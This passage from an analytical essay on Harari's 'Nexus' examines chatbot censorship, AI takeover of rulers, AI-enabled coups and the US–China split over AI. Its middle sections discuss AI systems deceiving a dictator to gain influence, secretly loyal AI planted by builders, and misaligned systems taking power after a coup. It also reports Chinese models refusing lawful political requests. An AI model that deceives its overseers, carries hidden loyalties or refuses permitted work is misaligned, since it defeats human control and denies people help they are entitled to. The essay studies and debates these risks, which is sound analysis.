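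The gap shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, so poorer technology cannot explain all of it. The version of ChatGLM in the study dated from before the rules took effect, which may be why it refused least, though its academic origins could explain that too. Pan and Xu say their comparison does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a tighter test in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the cities and the name of the government. Four Chinese models refused 86.1 per cent of the requests when they were set in China, 24.0 per cent when they were set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 per cent when they were set in an invented place. Kimi, one of the four, planned a petition for a Canadian city but refused to plan one for Chinese cities. American models also refused more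 often when the requests were set in China, at 22.9 per cent compared with none for the foreign democracy, so having a Chinese developer doesn't fully explain the difference.

The models were especially likely to refuse requests that involved organising people. They refused 53.7 per cent of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, compared with 23.6 per cent of requests to express support for it. This matches earlier research on Chinese internet censors, who often tolerated criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. But the models were less selective than those censors, refusing 42 per cent of requests to criticise the government without organising anyone. Three of them correctly labelled such criticism as non-mobilising 95.2 per cent of the time when the researchers asked them to classify it, so most of these refusals did not come from confusion. Liu and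 colleagues point out that a ruler loses useful information when software blocks complaints along with calls to protest.

Control is also uneven. *R1dacted* (2025) tested QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 10,030 sensitive prompts and found only 13 clear refusals, most of them about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that in the summer of 2025 DeepSeek refused only 2.5 per cent of English prompts and 2.7 per cent of Chinese ones across a wide range of social issues, although Chinese political topics stood out among the refusals. Some censorship comes from the service rather than the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's service sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer.

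These results weaken Harari's example considerably. Although a state cannot frighten a chatbot, it can frighten the company that makes it, and the company can train the model or add a filter. The state's influence may also reach foreign models. Waight (2026) shows how state-coordinated media can affect AI systems that the state does not regulate, through their training text. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that the American models GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

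Stopping a chatbot from discussing Tiananmen is much easier than making a security system trustworthy, though. A regulator can write a list of forbidden questions and check whether the model answers them. To find out whether an AI has left something out of its report on the defence minister, the regulator would need to know what the minister had done, which is what the ruler bought the AI to find out.

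### Would Congress and the courts stop it?

Harari thinks democracies are safer from this kind of takeover. He told Spotmedia that an AI that learned to manipulate the American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large companies and voluntary organisations. In a dictatorship, it would need to manipulate only one person. He says dictators are probably "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield", and fears that a few of them could endanger everyone by trusting AI too much.

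The comparison holds only while those other bodies have the power to say no and the time to use it. An American president can order a nuclear launch without asking Congress or a court, so in the United States, too, a single person makes that decision. A leader who has taken control of the courts and the press, as in Harari's example of rigged elections, has removed much of the protection Harari lists. But some dictatorships have a politburo or a military council whose members can remove the leader, and there an AI would have to deceive several suspicious people at once.

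Concentration among companies causes a different weakness. If the president's staff, members of Congress, judges and newspapers all relied on the same two or three AI systems to summarise documents and check facts, a fault or hidden bias in one system could mislead many of them in the same direction, even though they would remain legally independent. Harari observes that single giant companies are coming to dominate one area after another, even in capitalist countries. His rule for democracies in *Nexus* is that no government or company should hold all of a society's information, even if that means losing some efficiency.

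An AI could also try to persuade voters instead of the president. It would have to persuade many more people, but not all of them can check what they hear, and Harari fears that bots could ruin public debate. A country's protection depends on how many institutions get their information separately and can block a decision. Democracies usually have more of these institutions, though AI might reduce the number without anyone changing a law.

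### What if the AI stays loyal?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar reach nearly the opposite conclusion about rulers in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize or keep power needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers had to fire, officials had to process arrests and engineers had to keep the electricity on. Any of them could refuse, resign or warn the press, and this limited even dictators. Once AI systems can do these jobs, a ruler will need far fewer people, and if the systems obey only him, this limit will largely disappear.

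They describe three ways this could happen. A leader could openly deploy AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a loyalty that others fail to detect. Or a small group could keep the most powerful AI for itself and use it to plan strategy, design weapons or break into computers. The culprit might be a dictator, an elected head of government or the head of an AI company.

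On this view, AI removes the danger that Harari's first premise describes. Most of the leaders in Svolik's count fell because insiders turned against them, which a loyal machine would not do. An automated army would not have abandoned Ceaușescu in 1989. Iran's rulers, who survived in January because people were willing to shoot protesters for them, would no longer have to worry whether those people would do it again.

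The disagreement is about whether the AI would obey the ruler. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's scenario requires AI that reliably carries out a ruler's orders, including illegal and violent ones. Harari's scenario requires AI that consistently misleads the ruler in ways that increase its own influence, and hides this from anyone who checks. Occasional mistakes would not be enough, because a system that gave random bad advice would ruin the country without gaining control of it.

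The two sides can therefore disagree about what counts as safe. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems to refuse to help with a coup and several institutions to share control of military AI. A dictator would see an AI system's refusal to follow his orders as a failure of control, but that refusal could protect everyone else.

An AI secretly loyal to someone other than the dictator would make him a puppet without any rebellion by machines. If the intelligence chief, a foreign supplier or the company that built the system could decide what it told the ruler, that person or company would be in the position of Sejanus, with much better information. This seems the most plausible version of Harari's story, because it assumes only that someone controls the software and that the ruler is wrong about who it is.

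One danger could also lead to the other. A comment in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who seized power with AI would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems (those pursuing aims their makers did not intend) to take power. The plotters would have to trust the AI with the coup and could not easily use other people to control it. A ruler who had replaced his soldiers with machines because the soldiers might disobey would have no human force to use against those machines.

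### Can AI persuade and deceive well enough?

An AI would need to be persuasive to control a ruler by talking to him. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants in Britain, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants discussed an issue with a model, and the researchers compared their opinions with those of people who had not. Models became up to 51 per cent more persuasive when trained to persuade, and up to 27 per cent more persuasive when given different instructions. They persuaded mostly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make those claims less accurate.

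Tailoring the arguments to the individual added very little. This counts against the idea that an AI would gain control by learning a dictator's private fears, although a short chat with a stranger is a weak test of what years of daily contact could do. The participants were also members of the public giving opinions on policy. They did not have to decide whether to kill a minister, and they had no rival advisers to consult. But a ruler's AI might not need to be eloquent, because it would supply the evidence as well as the argument.

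In August 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published a risk report that partly addresses whether today's AI systems would try to control a dictator. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the report treats misalignment in high-stakes settings separately from automated research and from chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low as of July.

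The evaluation group METR examined that judgement in its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and much less because of safeguards or training. METR called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk.

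This counts against an algorithmic takeover in the near future, but it may not hold as models improve. METR was also reviewing one company's account of its own models, and did not study a ruler who depends on an AI for his intelligence reports. A security ministry might train its system to conceal things from other officials, connect it to the police and the army, and never allow an outside evaluation.

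## What is the Silicon Curtain, and is one forming?

In chapter 11 of *Nexus*, Harari describes two ways AI could ruin relations between countries. A few digital empires, or even a single one, might dominate other countries by controlling their data, software and AI. Or rival powers might build systems that no longer work together, until the people who use them can hardly agree on what is real. He calls the division between such rivals the Silicon Curtain, after the Iron Curtain of the Cold War. The Iron Curtain was partly barbed wire, but the Silicon Curtain would run through every phone, because the code on a phone determines which algorithms its owner deals with and who receives the owner's data. Both futures could happen together, since each rival might rule an empire on its own side.

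### Moving data when land stays put

Harari bases his idea of a digital empire on the Industrial Revolution. In *Humankind's Comparative Advantage* (Edwards, 2024), an interview for the IMF's magazine, he says that Britain industrialised first, followed by the United States, Japan and Russia, and that within a few decades these countries had conquered or indirectly dominated the whole world.

Harari compares what he calls data colonialism to the older kind, in which colonies sent raw cotton or rubber to the imperial country and its factories turned them into goods to sell. A data colony would send records of its people's purchases, faces and illnesses to a company abroad, which would train AI on them and sell the results back. Harari thinks this would bring political control too. In *Nexus* he asks readers to imagine that someone in Beijing or San Francisco holds the entire personal history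 of every politician, journalist and colonel in their country. With that much information, a foreign power might control the country without sending soldiers.

Harari thinks a single hub could hold most of the world's algorithmic power, because data crosses the world in a fraction of a second and algorithms take up little space. Old empires could not move a rubber plantation out of Malaya or a cotton field out of Egypt, and the local people could strike, rebel and eventually take it back. Harari cites a forecast by the accounting firm PwC that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, with 70 per cent of it going to China and North America.

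This is a good argument about data, but AI also needs chips, as well as land and electricity for data centres. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them. Neither the United States nor China can acquire a chip factory over the internet, as it can data. Data also differs from rubber because copying it leaves the original behind. An Egyptian hospital that sends its scans to California still has them, but lacks the chips and engineers to use them.

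The sociologist Nick Couldry and the media scholar Ulises Mejias were writing about data colonialism in 2018, but they meant something different by it than Harari does. Their *Preface for The Costs of Connection* describes companies turning every part of human life into a source of profit, Americans' lives as much as Egyptians'. The language of empire has since become common, and The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung* lists five books from 2022 to 2025 that use it in their titles. Harari's version is more useful for thinking about foreign policy, but it can make a company's power look like its government's. Elsewhere he does allow for companies, describing the AI race as one between two powers and several large firms, according to Dengi.ua's *AI Will Help Create New Empires*.

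### From incompatible chips to incompatible beliefs

Harari's account of the split starts with hardware. He told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that China is developing a different technology because Washington stopped selling it advanced chips. Brussels Signal's *Author Harari warns Europe risks becoming a ‘data colony’* quotes him as saying the new curtain runs "from chips to algorithms that produce news, music and finance".

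Different chips need different programming tools, so software written for one kind runs badly on the other. Developers on each side then build separate apps, governments write separate rules for them, and people get their news and entertainment from systems with little in common. In *Nexus*, Harari expects the two sides to disagree about basic questions, such as whether a person's online identity matters more than their body, or whether an AI can count as a person. He compares this to the quarrels over body and soul that once divided Christians, and suggests that separate information cocoons may replace the web.

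The weakest step in the argument is the one from separate chips to separate beliefs. DeepSeek has released models that run on both American Nvidia chips and Chinese Huawei chips and give the same answers on either. China's separate internet is also much older than the chip controls. China blocked Facebook in 2009, and Google moved its Chinese search engine out of the mainland in 2010. Censors separated the two publics while both were using American chips, so a split in hardware did not cause the separation, though it might make it harder to reverse.

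### A curtain with all humans on one side

In the prologue of *Nexus*, Harari gives the term another meaning. The Silicon Curtain might separate all humans, Americans and Chinese alike, from the AIs that rule them, leaving people inside a web of algorithms they cannot understand.

Harari thinks the political split makes this outcome more likely. If one country bans a dangerous kind of AI and its rival doesn't, the ban protects nobody. Fear of the rival also gives every government a reason to hurry. In *'India can't afford to leave AI to Chinese or Americans'* (2025), an interview with the Indian magazine The Week, he adds that an arms race could force people to hand more and more military control to AI to win battles. An AI seeking power could also offer to help one side against the other.

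The British conquest of India is a precedent that fits Harari's warning about a divided humanity very well, though he uses it for a different purpose. He told The Week that Indians ignored trains in the nineteenth century, and that the British conquered India because they had this technology. But the East India Company had beaten its main Indian rivals by 1818, decades before India's first passenger railway opened in 1853. Most of the Company's soldiers were Indian, and it gained territory by making alliances with some Indian rulers against others. A small group of outsiders took over a subcontinent largely because its rulers feared one another more than they feared the outsiders. The conquest is therefore weak support for the idea that the country with the best machines always wins.

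### Would the missiles fire?

Harari argues that a conflict between digital powers would be less stable than the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union. In his account, nuclear weapons kept the peace because both sides could predict the result of using them. Each side knew that if it fired first, enough of the enemy's missiles would survive to destroy it.

Digital weapons are easier to use and harder to predict. A state can black out a rival's power grid and deny it, which makes a small attack tempting. It also cannot be sure that its own weapons still work. China's generals may not know whether Americans have hacked their missiles, and an American admiral may not know whether his ships will respond to his commands. A government that thinks it has secretly disabled the enemy's missiles might decide it can strike without retaliation. It would also be in a hurry, because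 the enemy could find and remove the malware at any time.

The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay described a similar danger in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017). Nuclear deterrence depends on showing the enemy what you have, while a hacker has to hide a break-in or the enemy will repair the damage. In a crisis, both sides stand firm and expect the other to back down, because the victim believes its missiles work and the hacker believes they don't.

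States have apparently tried this kind of sabotage. The New York Times reported in 2017 that President Obama had ordered cyberattacks on North Korea's missile programme. Many of the missiles then failed in tests, but it was hard to tell how many of the failures were due to hackers and how many to poor workmanship.

That uncertainty also deters the attacker, which Harari's argument leaves out. Suppose a country has ten submarines carrying nuclear missiles, and its enemy has hacked each one separately, with a 90 per cent chance of success each time. The chance that all ten hacks work is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. At least one submarine could probably still fire, and its missiles could destroy many cities. Harari's fear makes more sense if all ten run the same software, because a single flaw could then disable the whole fleet and the attacker's chance would rise to 90 per cent. Even then,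 the attacker would run a one-in-ten risk of losing its own cities.

The nuclear standoff was also less predictable than Harari suggests. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had to guess that it was a false alarm. Digital attacks have so far stayed limited. Hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, when the country was already at war. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had gained access to American power, water and transport systems so that they could disrupt them in a future conflict, and the United States did not respond with force. Governments clearly find small digital attacks tempting, but a surprise first strike seems much less likely unless a leader already believes that war is coming and wants to use the malware while it still works.

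The Week quotes a passage in *Nexus* where Harari imagines a dozen rival empires instead of two, and expects more competition between them to increase the danger of armed conflict. More rivals would make it harder to work out who was behind an anonymous attack.

### Chip controls and the nineteen-day withdrawal

The best evidence for a split is in the chip trade. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and tightened the rules in each of the next two years. China responded by requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, which the electronics industry needs, from August 2023, and banned their sale to the United States in December 2024. In October 2025 it announced much wider controls on rare earths, then suspended them for a year after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce.

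The United States has also moved to loosen its controls. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying Nvidia chips and had told state-funded data centres to use domestic ones. The split in hardware was therefore partly China's choice, and looser American controls might not reverse it.

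In 2026 the US government applied export controls to AI models themselves. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes how the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

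Anthropic does not offer its models in China, so the withdrawal is little evidence for or against a curtain between the United States and China. It fits Harari's idea of a digital empire much better, because it showed foreign customers of an American company that Washington could take away a service they relied on. Euronews' opinion article *America can switch off the world's AI. Europe must adapt* (2026), published the day before the models returned, makes this point in its headline. There was a military precedent in March 2025, when Washington suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images for several days during a dispute between the two governments.

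### Chinese models on Western computers

AI models cross the divide much more easily than chips do. Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. In late 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese models had 17.1 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main public library of such models, in the year to August 2025, while American models had 15.8 per cent. *State of AI* (2025) is a study by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. It found that Chinese open-weight models averaged about 13 per cent of weekly use on OpenRouter over a year, and nearly 30 per cent in some weeks.

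Both figures are more than a year old, and OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models, so the figures probably overstate the Chinese share of ordinary use. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea of two sealed digital worlds. Airbnb, a Californian company, said in 2025 that its customer service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

Open weights also weaken data colonialism, because a company that runs a model on its own computers sends no data to the developer, and the developer cannot switch the model off. But the company still receives whatever the developer trained into the model, including the political refusals that Pan and Xu measured. The supply of open models also depends on Chinese companies and their government, either of which could decide to keep the next model private.

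### What Trump and Xi left unwritten

*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reported that Washington had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents after a summit between the two countries' leaders. Such a channel could help with the danger Harari describes, because if an AI system accidentally caused a blackout, its owners could say so before the victim took it for an attack.

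Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, wrote that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account mentioned keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, noted that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement.

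The omission matters because the promise is vague. An officer could be involved in the decision by approving every target or, arguably, by supervising a hundred drones with seconds to stop each one. In November 2024 the White House at least published a statement that Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 talks are broader, but neither side has published a commitment precise enough for the other to check.

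### A third empire, and customers who buy from both

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, counts three powers in *Digital Empires* (2023). The American model leaves most decisions to companies, the Chinese model serves the state, and the European Union's model starts from the rights of citizens. American companies sell their services around the world, Chinese firms build networks and surveillance systems abroad, and the EU writes rules that foreign companies follow in order to sell to Europeans. Beyond the Horizon, a think tank that has applied *Nexus* to the US–China rivalry, also treats European regulation as a "third path". Bradford doubts that the United States and China will break with each other completely, because each would lose too much. She also gives more attention than Harari does to the fights between governments and their own technology companies.

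Her map explains regulation better than it explains AI itself. The EU can fine an American company or make it change a product, but in June 2026 no European law could have brought Anthropic's models back.

Middle-sized countries can also buy from both sides. Saudi Arabia has ordered large numbers of Nvidia chips, and its state oil company, Aramco, runs DeepSeek's model in its own data centre. Singapore's national AI programme, which had used models from the American company Meta, built a 2025 version of its Southeast Asian language model on Qwen. So far, countries have found it easier to mix American and Chinese models than to mix chips. The United States does not always tolerate buying from both sides. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system running on Huawei chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later, after it drew attention in Washington.

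### Digital vassals

In a talk at Prague's Forum Karlín in October 2026, Harari called the United States and China "AI empires" and gave a small country like the Czech Republic three options, according to Impuls' *Člověk může být jako kuře. Nepochopí, proč jej AI usmrtí, varuje expert*. It can become a vassal of one of these empires, build its own independent AI, which is nearly impossible, or act together with the rest of the EU, which he recommends. A summary published in November 2026 by the Kyrgyz news site K-News, *Харари: грядет эпоха цифровых вассальных государств*, adds an example of how vassalage could affect ordinary people. A company in Prague would have little reason to hire a local lawyer if an AI lawyer from Texas knew all Czech and EU law, answered at any hour and cost far less. The profits would go to Texas, and the US government would not send monthly cheques to unemployed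 lawyers in Prague.

Harari had given Britain a similar choice. *赫拉利：英国已被美国AI帝国主义逼到绝路* (2026), a video summary on the Chinese portal Sina, reports him saying that Britain could accept vassalage, spend £500 billion on a British AI by cutting health care and welfare, or rejoin the EU at once and share the cost. Munchau (2026), in *Rejoining the EU would throttle Britain’s AI industry*, objects that EU rules would make much of the existing investment in British AI obsolete. He points out that British AI companies raised €12.6 billion in the first half of 2026, more than those in the whole EU. That sum is about 2 per cent of Harari's £500 billion.

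People in Britain were using the same language that month. Woollacott (2026), in *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*, reports that the trade body UKAI wanted a unified plan for AI sovereignty in the autumn budget. Stan (2026), in *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*, reports that George Williamson, the head of the Alan Turing Institute, argued that Britain needs its own AI because a foreign supplier could cut it off. Both speak for organisations that could gain from more public money for British AI, though the June withdrawal gives their argument some force. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) favours cooperation among middle powers, which need not mean joining the EU. Harari also recommended broader cooperation in 2025, when he told The Week that India should pool research money and agree rules with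 the EU, Brazil, Australia and its South Asian neighbours.

Harari's three options leave out open-weight models. A government could download one and run it at home, where no foreign power could switch it off. The model would be some months behind the best, and the government would still need to buy chips, although those already installed would keep working after an export ban. Such a model would probably be good enough for a tax office or a hospital. It might not be for an air force facing an enemy with the newest systems, so Harari's case for sharing the cost with other countries is much stronger there.
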